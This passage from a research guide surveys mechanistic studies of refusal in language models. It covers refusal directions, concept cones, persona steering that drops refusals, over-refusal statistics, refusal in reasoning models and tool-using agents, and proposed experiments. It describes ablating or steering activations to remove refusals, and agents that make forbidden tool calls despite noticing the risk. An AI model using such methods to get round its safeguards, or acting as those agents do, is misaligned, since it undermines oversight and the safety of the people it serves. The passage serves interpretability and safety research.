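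Running the experiment on a new model is also worthwhile when two papers disagree about that model, or when a developer claims that a release keeps its refusals under ablation and nobody independent has checked. Someone building a harm monitor has to find the direction in the model they want to monitor. In that case the replication is a step in the project, and a paragraph is enough to report it.

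### When a matching preprint appears

In a project lasting months, there is a fair chance that somebody else will post a paper on the same question. Before reading that paper closely, it helps to write down the results so far and the analyses still planned, so that you can show later which decisions you made independently.

The next step is to compare the designs claim by claim: the models, the prompts, how each study computes the direction, the measurements, and the controls. Abstracts can make two studies look more alike than they are. In July 2026, *Minionese* might have alarmed someone with Ivanova's plan, since it also covered low-resource languages and refusal directions. But its direction came from English, so it had not tested the plan's central question, whether directions from Bashkir or Tajik would transfer.

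What to do then depends on the overlap:

- Replicate if the preprint makes the same claim on thin evidence, such as one model or a few dozen prompts. Two groups that reach the same answer without seeing each other's work provide stronger evidence than one. Disagreement is more interesting still, provided the second group can find out why.

- Narrow the project if the preprint settles one claim but not the others. The settled claim becomes background, and the experiments go to the rest.

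- Combine if the two studies have different strengths. One group may have better translations and the other more models. A short email to the authors costs little, and they may already know which experiment should come next.

- Stop if the preprint tests the same claims with a better design and the remaining work would not change the answer. A brief public note with any finished results is still useful. The hours already spent are a bad reason to continue.

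For a first project I would usually narrow.

 It keeps the code and data in use, and the new preprint often names the next question in its limitations.

Conferences have rules to protect authors from being scooped at the last moment, and the rules differ:

- For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS generally counted papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as contemporaneous. Reviewers could not reject a submission because of a comparison with such a paper. Authors still had to cite and discuss it, and to compare results where feasible. The rule treated preprints and published papers alike.

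- ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* policy does not require authors to discuss work made public less than two months before the full-paper deadline. It counts such work as independent, unless the two papers share authors.

- ICLR, in its guide for 2026 reviewers, also used a two-month window, but only for peer-reviewed publications. Authors did not have to compare their work with papers available only as preprints, however old, though the guide strongly encouraged them to cite any they knew of.

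Suppose a conference deadline falls on 31 January 2027. Under ICML's rule, the window would open around the start of December 2026, so Ivanova's October paper would count as prior work and a submission on Bashkir would have to discuss it. Under ICLR's 2026 rule, the submission would not have to compare its results with that paper while it was still only a preprint. Organisers can change these rules every year, so authors should read the current version.

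None of the rules allows authors to use a paper without citing it. NeurIPS counts any paper that influenced a submission as prior work, whatever its date, and gives extra scrutiny to submissions that closely resemble contemporaneous papers. A dated search log and the notes from before reading the preprint are useful under that scrutiny.

The rules also affect how many small papers a newcomer should plan. For 2027, ICLR limited each author to one submission on which no author had previously published at a major machine-learning venue. ICLR reported that about 20% of submissions to the 2026 conference had no author qualified to review. NeurIPS prohibits "thin slicing", submitting several very similar papers in the hope that one gets in. Four papers that each repeat the refusal experiment on a different model family would be a clear example. One paper explaining why the four families differ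 would be worth more anyway.

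## Whether refusal uses one direction or several

At least eight papers in 2026 compared directions related to refusal, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Part of the trouble is that "refusal uses one direction" can mean three things:

- **One vector is enough.** Adding or removing some vector changes whether the model refuses.
- **Only one vector works.** No vector pointing elsewhere has the same effect.
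- **The model uses one axis.** Whatever the reason for refusing, later layers read a single number from the activation, and that number decides.

Many different vectors can cause refusal even if the model uses only one direction. Suppose a toy model's activation has two components, a and b, and the model refuses when a + b reaches 4. If a harmless request starts at (0, 0), adding (4, 0), (0, 4) or (2, 2) causes refusal. The first two vectors are perpendicular, but the model still uses one direction because refusal depends only on the sum.

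Now suppose the model refuses when *either* a or b reaches 4. Adding (4, 0) or (0, 4) still causes refusal, so someone who tried only those vectors would see no difference. Adding (2, 2) does not cause refusal, because neither component reaches 4, and this shows that the model has two separate triggers.

Arditi and colleagues showed that intervening on one direction is enough to control refusal. Their experiments did not rule out other directions that would also work, or show that the model uses only one.

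### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for other directions that control refusal. They required that adding more of a direction steadily made refusal more likely, and that removing it stopped refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones. They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones.

A cone starts from N perpendicular basis vectors of length 1, written b₁ to b_N. It contains every vector of the form

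r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive.

With two basis vectors, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. It excludes negative weights because they would push against refusal. Every direction in the cone has to control refusal, including mixtures of the basis vectors.

The team sampled and tested 256 directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tried from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a sample became less effective as the number of dimensions rose, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small Qwen models than in large ones. So the number of dimensions depends on how weak an effect the researcher accepts, rather than being a count of parts inside the model.

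Concept cones show that more than one vector can control refusal, but they don't show whether the model uses one axis or several. The toy model that adds a and b uses only their sum, yet it also has a two-dimensional cone, because adding enough of any non-negative mixture of the two directions brings the sum to 4.

### Why perpendicular vectors may not be independent

It is tempting to treat perpendicular directions as separate mechanisms, because removing one leaves the component along the other unchanged. If r·v = 0 and v has length 1, then

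r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x

Removing a direction v orthogonal to r leaves the component along r unchanged only at the layer where the removal takes place. For example, if x = (3, 4), r = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), removing v gives (3, 0), and the component along r is still 3. If the next layer then adds half of the second component to the first, the component along r stays at 3, whereas without the removal it would have become 3 + 2 = 5. Removing v has therefore reduced the component along r at the next layer.

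The same thing happens in real models. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. When they removed either direction on 128 harmful requests, the other weakened in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

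cos(x, λ) = cos(x without μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x without λ, μ)

Here "x without μ" is the activation at that layer when the experimenter removes μ throughout the model. In words, removing either direction does not change how closely the activations align with the other.

The team found several directions that nearly met this condition and still controlled refusal, although each additional one had a weaker effect. The effects were partly additive, and the team concluded that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

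That conclusion goes further than the definition supports, because representational independence concerns how strongly two directions appear in the activations, not which parts of the model turn them into a refusal. The researchers also acknowledge that they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The team computed refusal vectors by three methods in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they traced a circuit, meaning the connections inside the model that carry its effect to the output. In both models, roughly a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the difference-in-means vector's effect.

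The circuits overlapped by about 90%, and each vector kept most of its effect when it could act only through a circuit found for another vector. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. Low cosine similarity between two vectors is therefore weak evidence that they use separate mechanisms.

However, Cheng and colleagues chose all three vectors to control the same behaviour at the same layer, and did not test representationally independent directions. Tracing circuits for independent directions would be a useful follow-up. If these directions belong to separate mechanisms, their circuits should overlap much less than 90%.

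### Eleven categories of refusal

Joad and colleagues varied the reason for refusing. Six of their 11 categories cover safety or policy refusals, such as refusing hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits and cover requests it cannot fulfill and requests that treat it as a person. Two more cover incomplete questions and questions with no determinate answer, and the last covers over-refusal.

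The team computed a difference-in-means direction for each category from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older 7B Qwen model.

In Gemma, cosine similarities between the refusal directions for different categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6. They ranged from −0.06 between incomplete requests and over-refusal to 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes. Noise does not explain the differences, because directions estimated from separate samples of one category had average similarities above 0.95. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and policy and the other for limits and missing information.

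The test set contained 100 prompts that call for refusal and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma raised refusal to at least 92% on the first group and over-refusal to at least 93% on the harmless group. Llama and Qwen mostly behaved the same way. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as one control, producing nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

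The evidence for "nearly the same" is weaker than it looks, because differences can't show up when a model refuses almost everything. At one intermediate strength in Gemma, over-refusal was 38 to 40% for the four categories about limits and missing information, and 56 to 82% for the others. Gemma refused 91 to 99% of the prompts it should refuse in every category.

One direction may have a stronger effect than another when equal amounts are added, so a fairer test would scale each direction to give the same refusal rate and then compare over-refusal. The figures for weak additions also need checking, because they show over-refusal of 20 to 29% when the unmodified model is supposed to refuse 50% of the harmless prompts, and adding a refusal direction should not halve that rate.

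There was an exception too. Adding the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen at 50% refusal and 47% over-refusal, almost where it started.

The directions differed more in how the model refused. With the direction for incomplete requests, a model asked how to steal money from an old lady replied that it did not understand. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals in a test of 25 prompts cited its limits as an AI, but in Llama and Qwen the direction for that category mostly produced safety refusals.

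Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals for hate speech and crime, but 30 to 50% remained in most non-safety categories. Incomplete requests were an exception in Llama (11%) and Qwen (15%). Llama still refused 43% of one set of safety prompts, so whether a category concerns safety does not fully predict how many refusals remain.

The team had selected these prompts based on Gemma's behaviour. For Llama and Qwen, the figures show how often the models refused after ablation, but not how much their refusal rates fell.

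A direction can also be enough to cause refusal without being necessary for it. In Gemma, removing ten of the 11 category directions, one at a time, reversed at most 4% of refusals, although adding any of them caused refusal.

Joad and colleagues explain these results by suggesting that all kinds of refusal share a core of features, while other features set the style or subject. They used sparse autoencoders to rank the features that fired more often on refused prompts than on harmless ones. In the three Gemma layers they examined, any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features. Adding a direction built from ten of a category's features usually increased refusal, while random features had much weaker effects.

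The overlap needs a control because the team read the features at a fixed template token just before the answer, where a limited set of features may be active whatever the prompt. Ranking features for a distinction unrelated to refusal, such as cooking versus sport questions, would show how much overlap to expect even when refusal isn't involved.

Over-refusal may be the least settled category. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, treat it as a distinct type of refusal, an error rather than intended behaviour. In a side experiment, Joad and colleagues compared harmless prompts the model wrongly refused with harmless prompts it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction. The direction they label "over-refusal" in the main experiment comes from unsafe prompts and harmless lookalikes,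 so its similarity of 0.63 to the general safety direction is weak evidence about mistaken refusals.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model may also decline because it doesn't know the answer. Researchers often call this abstention, a term that also covers asking for clarification.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four prompts. Each set contains a request about something invented or unsupported, a similar request that is unsafe, and an answerable version of each. Because the prompts in a set share a topic and format, subtracting the answerable versions should leave mainly the features specific to refusal.

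They tested three models, each with and without extra training in both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. The team also reports that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction, scaled to length 1, lies along the line halfway between them. That figure is not additional evidence, because it follows from the cosine similarity c:

projection = √((1 + c)/2)

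For c = 0.70 this gives 0.92, and for c = 0.79 it gives 0.95. Even perpendicular directions would score 0.71.

The team then trained classifiers to detect one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Classifiers trained on safety prompts were 80 to 86% accurate on knowledge prompts, but those trained on knowledge prompts were only 58 to 63% accurate on safety prompts, where guessing gives 50%. Son and colleagues infer that the safety direction carries more of the shared signal. The knowledge classifiers may instead have learned to recognise invented names, which don't help to identify unsafe requests.

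The two kinds of refusal differed much more in the last layers. In those layers, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the directions separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about what information is available. The researchers call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then determines the reason. In line with this, adding either direction to harmless prompts generally increased refusal, though much more in Llama than in Gemma.

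Aaliyan's 2026 workshop paper, *Two Refusals or One?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the safety and knowledge directions were almost perpendicular at every layer. Removing the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, while abstention went from 82% to 88%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) added ambiguity as a third reason not to answer. It used pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, while the same question about "the 2006 film" is not. In Qwen3-4B, cosine similarities between the three directions were 0.09 to 0.19. These are small but larger than chance, since the cosine similarity between two random directions in this model is usually within about 0.02 of zero.

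| Study | Models | Layers compared | Similarity of safety and knowledge directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 | The layer where they are most alike | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | All layers | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | The most effective layer for each direction | 0.19 |

The choice of model probably doesn't explain the gap, since two of the studies tested the same model, Gemma 2 9B. Son and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.71, while Aaliyan found 0.12 at the layer where the safety direction was strongest.

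The prompts are a more likely cause of the gap. Son and colleagues wrote their knowledge prompts in sensitive areas such as personal data and fraud, to match the safety prompts. The model may treat a request for an invented person's phone number as a privacy violation as well as a question it can't answer. Running both sets of prompts through Gemma 2 9B and comparing the directions at every layer would show how much of the gap comes from the prompts. A newcomer could do this with code from a replication.

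The direction also depends on the method used to compute it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares cases where a model declined with cases where it gave a wrong answer, and reports that difference-in-means and a trained linear probe give clearly different directions on the same data. Difference-in-means connects the centres of the two groups. The probe gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely within a group, so it separates individual cases better. Neither result is wrong, but directions from papers that use different methods may not match.

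Itai and colleagues also found that the directions affect one another despite their low similarity. When they subtracted the safety direction, the model named an actress for a film character who doesn't exist instead of admitting uncertainty. The effects were asymmetric. Changing the ambiguity direction affected abstention for lack of knowledge but not safety refusals, while changing either the safety or the lack-of-knowledge direction affected all three behaviors.

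This does not necessarily contradict Aaliyan. Subtraction, unlike ablation, can push the component along a direction well below zero. If questions about unknown facts have only a small component along the safety direction, ablation would barely affect them, but subtraction still could.

### Persona and refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied how a model's persona, which is not itself a reason for refusing, affects refusal. They computed a vector for a compliant persona and added it while the models processed 313 harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 97% to 2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69% to 32% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

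Most of the new answers in Llama were not harmful compliance. The researchers classed 42% of all responses as bypassing refusal and 56% as degenerate, meaning incoherent or only partly revealing. A standard score for harmful answers was 7%, which would have made the model look largely safe. This is a reason to count broken text separately when steering refusal.

The persona and refusal directions had cosine similarities of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li argue that the persona vector therefore can't work by directly cancelling the refusal direction. But adding a vector of length L with a similarity of −0.18 subtracts 0.18L along the refusal direction, which could matter if L is large. Repeating the experiment after removing that component from the persona vector would test whether the vector's effect depends on it.

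They conclude that persona acts late, after the model has computed whether to refuse, by controlling whether the refusal reaches the output. Their main evidence is that removing the persona component restored refusal in Llama to 97%, while removing a random direction left it at 2%. However, they removed the component at the same layer where they had added it, which largely undoes the change. Removing it two layers earlier had no effect, as expected, because it had not yet been added.

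Removing the persona component two layers *after* the addition is better evidence. This restored refusal to 86%, so the effect still depended largely on that component at that point. Removing it four layers after the addition restored refusal to only 50%.

The researchers added the persona vector after the layer where they take refusal to form, so the experiment could not have detected any influence of persona at earlier layers. It shows that persona can affect whether a model expresses a refusal, but it does not show whether persona also affects the refusal direction itself.

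A follow-up could use ordinary instructions to give the model a more cautious persona, then measure the activations' component along the refusal direction at each layer on harmless but borderline requests. If the persona affects only expression, refusals should increase, but the component should stay the same as without the persona until the late layers. This experiment would also help explain the effect of system prompts on Llama-2, which is currently unexplained.

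### Where the accounts agree

The papers agree that more than one vector can change refusal, and that vectors pointing in quite different directions can have similar effects on behaviour. Joad and colleagues, Son and colleagues, and Itai and colleagues all find something shared between kinds of refusal, though they disagree about how much is shared.

Several apparent disagreements come from definitions:

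- **What counts as refusal.** Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all their models refused. Itai and colleagues also counted requests for clarification. A model that says it can't draw a picture may just be describing its abilities, so there is no reason to expect safety ablation to change that answer.
- **What the prompts contrast.** A difference-in-means vector picks up everything that differs between the two sets, including topic. Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in harmfulness, which models may represent separately from refusal, and the training data can change the geometry as well.
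- **What counts as independent.** It may mean perpendicular vectors, representational independence or separate circuits. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Son and colleagues disagree with Aaliyan about whether safety and knowledge refusals share a dominant direction. Differences in definition explain this disagreement less easily, because both claim to answer the same question.

Counting refusal directions again would add little. A new category, dataset or method can give a new direction, and researchers already expect its cosine similarity with the others to fall between 0 and 1. A project would add more if two accounts of refusal led to different predictions about its result.

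### An experiment with half doses

The toy models suggest such a project. If two directions feed one axis, half the usual amount of each should work as well as the full amount of one. If they are separate triggers, two half doses should do much less. The experiment uses activation addition on harmless prompts:

1. Compute a safety direction and a missing-knowledge direction in one open-weight model, using closely matched prompts. Subtract from the knowledge direction any part that lies along the safety direction. Otherwise the two would add up simply because they overlap.

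2. On one set of harmless, answerable prompts, find how much of each direction makes the model refuse half the time. This is its full dose. If the knowledge direction no longer causes refusal after step 1, that is already evidence that its effect came from the shared part.

3. On a new set, add half a dose of each direction alone, then both half doses together.

Suppose each half dose alone makes the model refuse 10% of prompts. If the directions share one axis, the combination should bring refusal back to about 50%. If they are separate triggers that act independently, the expected rate is

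1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.10) = 0.19

The rate would be lower still if both directions tend to affect the same prompts. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about ten percentage points at most, so 19% and 50% are easy to distinguish. Working near the middle of the range also avoids the problem in Joad and colleagues' experiments, where nearly every direction had already reached its maximum effect.

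The calculation assumes that later layers respond roughly in proportion to what the experimenter adds. The experimenter can check this by combining half doses of two safety directions computed from separate halves of the prompts. The combination should give about 50%, and if it doesn't, the main result is hard to interpret. A second control replaces one half dose with a random vector of the same length. In every condition, the experimenter should count broken text separately from refusals.

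A result near 50% would support the shared control that Joad et al. and Son et al. describe. It would show that the two effects meet somewhere between the layer of addition and the output, though the model might still detect the two reasons separately before that. A result near 19% would support Aaliyan and weaken the case for a shared core.

Recording the reason the model gives for each refusal would also help test whether it commits to refusing before it selects a reason. If it does, the combined dose should produce about as many refusals as a full dose of either direction, but with a mixture of safety and knowledge reasons.

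## Refusal in models that reason step by step or use tools

The 2024 experiment read activations at the fixed template tokens between the user's request and the reply. An ordinary chat model must either refuse or answer at that point, because its next token begins the reply. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, and may arrive at a refusal anywhere in it. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a database or an email account, must either refuse or continue at every step.

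A second problem is that a model picks each token partly at random and uses it as input for everything that follows, so the same request can end in a refusal in one run and an answer in the next. Changing the activations while the model writes also changes the text, which then influences the rest of the output. The original experiment cannot separate this influence from the direct effect of changing the activations.

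### Where reasoning models decide

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point at which four open-weight models decide whether to refuse. Three of them (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B) are distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, went through reinforcement learning that included reasoning about safety policies.

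The team collected 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. Each model wrote five chains of thought per request and five answers per chain, and an automatic judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If all the answers from one chain score 0 and all those from another score 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across both chains but 0 within each, so the choice of chain explains the whole difference.

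Holding the chain of thought fixed reduced the spread in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation within a chain averaged 0.003. Small samples account for a little of the reduction, since the standard deviation of coin flips would average about 0.43 in groups of five and 0.49 in groups of 25, but they can't explain a fall to nearly zero.

A finished chain often includes the decision, so this result doesn't show when the model made it. The team therefore cut chains after each sentence and had the model complete each shortened chain ten times. They used 32 requests per model, chosen because the outcome depended heavily on the chain. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the completions often reached the same outcome after a single sentence, and opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, agreement between completions grew gradually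 along the chain. Distillation may explain this difference, but the two models also differ in size.

The team then repeated the 2024 ablation. Removing one direction made all four models answer harmful requests more often, but the effect was less reliable than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30%, whereas the average loss in 2024 was under 1%. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in these models. The loss could also come from small errors that build up over a long chain. Removing a random direction over equally long outputs would show how much of the loss comes from length.

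In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested whether the activations or the written chain of thought determine whether a model refuses. They used 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refuses. The model still refused about 60% of them when the researchers changed the activations but kept the original chain, and about half when they replaced the chain but left the activations alone. So both contribute to the decision, at least in this model.

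In the same study, a search for stock refusal phrases found only 36% of the refusals in 50 answers that the team had labelled by hand, while a safety classifier found 84%. Code reused from a replication may therefore undercount refusals if it relies on this kind of search.

### An early prediction is not an early decision

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, place the decision whether to refuse earlier. They trained linear probes on the activation at the first token of the chain of thought in four models, including GPT-OSS-20B. The probes correctly ranked a run that ended in refusal against one that ended in compliance 84 to 95% of the time. Probes given only the first word did little better than chance.

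They also cut chains at 20% of their length and generated eight answers from each. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of answers that are refusals. This measure is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. The average was below 0.2, roughly the value for a 95-to-5 split.

This seems to conflict with the gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, but the two teams used different requests. Ri's team averaged over thousands of requests, including many that a model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers. Yamaguchi's team picked requests that a model refused in some runs and answered in others.

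A probe can score well on average by recognising which requests the model usually refuses. It cannot predict differences between runs of the same request that start with the same token, because the activations at that token are identical. When such runs end differently, the outcome must depend on something later in the chain of thought.

### Where to read a long output

The studies that track a refusal signal across tokens disagree about when it drops. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that the signal stays high while poorly aligned models reason, then drops just before the answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that it drops at the first generated token in three distilled DeepSeek models also tested by Yin, Leong and colleagues.

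| Study | Signal | Layers | Pattern along the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Score from one probe, trained on final tokens | Last | High, then a sharp fall at the closing tokens |
| Yang, Yu and colleagues | Component along vectors from a matching chat model | Average of all | Sharp fall at the first token |
| Ri and colleagues | Distance between runs that end in refusal and in compliance | Last | Large at the start, small in the middle, large at the end |

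The first and third patterns are compatible. If refusing and complying runs both represent harm in the middle of the chain, a probe gives both a high score and the distance between them is small.

The score may fall at the first token partly because of the word the model is about to write. A chat model is about to apologise there, while the distilled models usually begin with "Okay" or "Alright", even in runs that end in refusal. The position still matters for behaviour, since starting the chain with a single safety-related word cut harmful answers from 49% to 20% in one model and from 37% to 4% in another. The late drop also has causal support, since harmful answers fell below 10% when Yin's team weakened the roughly 3% of attention heads that pushed the score down.

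A signal of harm is also easy to mistake for a signal of refusal. Yin's probe learned from refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it could be detecting either harm or refusal. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a study of a medical model, tracked the two separately on 20 unsafe requests. Safety concern appeared while the model read the request, whether or not it went on to refuse. An explicit refusal stance appeared in all 14 cases where the model refused and in none of the other six, and it formed mainly during generation.

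For a new study, the safest positions to measure are those that occur in every run: the end of the request, the first token of the chain, the marker that closes it, the first token of the answer and, in an agent, the token before each tool call. Positions set as a percentage of the chain's length are less reliable, because the model may be weighing a policy halfway through one chain and drafting the answer halfway through another. Averaging over the whole chain can hide a change that lasts only a few tokens. At each position, the experimenter should compare harmful and harmless requests and check whether a direction computed elsewhere still works.

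### Whether the written reasons match the outcome

When a model decides to refuse in its chain of thought, it usually does refuse. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for bounding the probability that an answer breaks a rule, tested two reasoning models on requests for toxic text. Of the chains in which the model decided to refuse, only 5.8% for one model and 3.0% for the other led to an answer the tool certified as risky.

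The intermediate arguments matter less. Ri's team found that 15 to 34% of reasoning chains switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. Between 71 and 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answer. The rest nearly always moved it in the direction the text implied, so written deliberation sometimes affects the answer.

Mismatches between reasoning and action are clearer in tool use. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measures cases in which a model identifies a risk in its reasoning but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. Internal signals can also affect refusal without appearing in the text. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) attributes only 4 to 10% of a change in one model's refusals to its written remarks about being tested.

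*Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of a model's reasoning is enough to change what the model does. A change in behavior after deleting part of a chain of thought therefore doesn't by itself show that the deleted reasons mattered. Comparing partial reasoning with neutral filler is a fairer test.

### Refusal when a model can act

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compares how often eight open-weight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, refuse the same requests in chat and with tools. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks with simulated tools. Every model refused less often with tools, with drops ranging from 15.5 percentage points in Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 in Llama-3.1-8B.

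Intermediate conditions helped locate the cause. A system prompt describing the model as an autonomous assistant made little consistent difference, but showing the model the tools while still asking for a written answer produced 35 to 88% of the total fall.

The models still represented harm when they had tools. A harm direction computed from chat requests distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the tool setting, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. (AUROC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher along the direction than a random harmless one.) But at the same score along a shared harm direction, models refused less often when they had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues describe this as a higher threshold for refusal.

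The chat baseline complicates that account because the models also refused 23 to 61% of the requests the study classed as harmless, which they had no tools to carry out in chat. Part of the fall in refusals could therefore be a general shift towards acting. Reporting refusals of harmless requests in both settings would show whether the models became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just more willing to proceed.

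In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and used 20 fixed rules to flag unsafe tool calls. When given ordinary tools, five models each made unsafe calls on between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests they refused in chat. Lower activation along the refusal direction predicted these calls, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86.

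Restoring the activation to its chat value prevented 13 to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma 3 27B. The models mostly stopped calling tools rather than making safer calls. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction explains only part of the failure.

Their choice of direction weakens that conclusion. They selected the layer where harmful and harmless activations were furthest apart, without requiring that the direction affect refusal. Removing the direction raised refusal in Qwen and Gemma, so in those models it is not a refusal direction in the 2024 sense. Restoring it may therefore have been the wrong test.

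The two papers also differ on whether tools weaken the signal itself. Gupta's team saw it fall in four of five models. Rodríguez's team also saw a shift, but it was no larger than the shift along random directions, as expected if a new prompt format moves activations in general. Gupta's data would need the same comparison to show whether the fall is specific to this signal.

### How much is still open

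As of early December 2026, a fair number of papers study when a reasoning model's refusal or compliance is determined, but most use small models, especially distilled DeepSeek ones. Averaging results over easy requests again would add little. It would be worth resolving the conflicting curves and testing whether results from distilled models hold for larger models trained with reinforcement learning.

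Work on written reasons is more limited, because most studies compare the text with the final answer and few compare it with an internal signal. It is well established that models refuse less when they use tools, but the explanations date only from September and October. Gupta's models had no planning or memory, and Rodríguez's team switched reasoning off where they could, so neither paper explains refusal in an agent that reasons.

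Whether a refusal persists over a long task is the least studied question. A search found studies of behaviour, but none that tracks refusal-related activations from step to step. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm tasks. The refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40% in GPT-4.1-nano and fell sharply from about 80% in Grok 4 Fast. However, padding lengthens the input without adding steps to the task, and *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents' performance declines with the number of steps, not the length of the context. A persistence study should therefore vary step count and context length separately.

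It also needs a model that refuses. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found several open models that never refused. Some other agents accepted a task at the first step and refused partway through, so testing only the first step underestimates refusal.

A harmless version could adapt the task in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), in which an agent checks a server's health and is told to halt after its first or second command. The experimenter could extend the task and see whether the agent later resumes. However, obeying a halt order may not involve the refusal direction, so the experimenter would first have to check whether it does.

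### A small experiment on when the decision becomes fixed

A smaller experiment using only harmless prompts is enough to study the timing question. XSTest and OR-Bench contain requests that sound dangerous but aren't, and reasoning models refuse some of them inconsistently. Olmo-3-7B-Think is suitable because it refused 21% of the harmless prompts in Ri's tests.

1. Run each of 300 harmless prompts ten times. Keep about 30 that the model refused in three to seven runs, and choose one refusing and one answering run for each.

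2. Cut both chains after the first sentence and at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of their length, and generate ten continuations from each cut. Call the decision fixed at the first cut where at least nine of the ten agree, provided they also agree at every later cut. An evenly split request would reach nine by chance at a given cut only about 2% of the time.

3. Using the remaining prompts, compute a difference-in-means direction at each cut between runs that ended in refusal and runs that ended in an answer. Then check, in each of the 30 pairs, whether the refusing run has the larger component along it. If there is no real difference, a split of 21 to 9 or more extreme has a probability of about 4%.

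4. Train a text classifier on the same shortened chains as a baseline. If it predicts the outcome equally well, the activations add nothing to reading the chain.

Both runs in a pair have identical activations at the end of the prompt, so any difference in their scores there means the code has a bug. Another way to check the code is to run the cutting procedure on ordinary reasoning problems, where *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that models typically commit to an answer after a single pivotal step.

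If the signal fails at the start of the chain, the paired runs should differ by the first sentence. If it fails at the end, answering runs should look like refusing ones until the last few tokens, so the experiment also needs a measurement at the marker that ends the chain. A difference that appears before the decision is fixed would be the most useful result for safety, because a developer could still intervene.

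Step 2 needs about 3,600 continuations, and generating long outputs takes most of the compute. The result would apply to mistaken refusals, which may depend on a different direction from refusals of genuinely harmful requests. It would also be correlational until someone changed the activations while holding the text fixed.

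## How training creates the refusal direction and can protect it

Studies of finished chat models show where refusal is, but a developer who wants it to be harder to remove has to change the training that produces it. Post-training usually has three stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** The model learns to imitate example replies. For harmful requests the examples are refusals, and many of them begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry".
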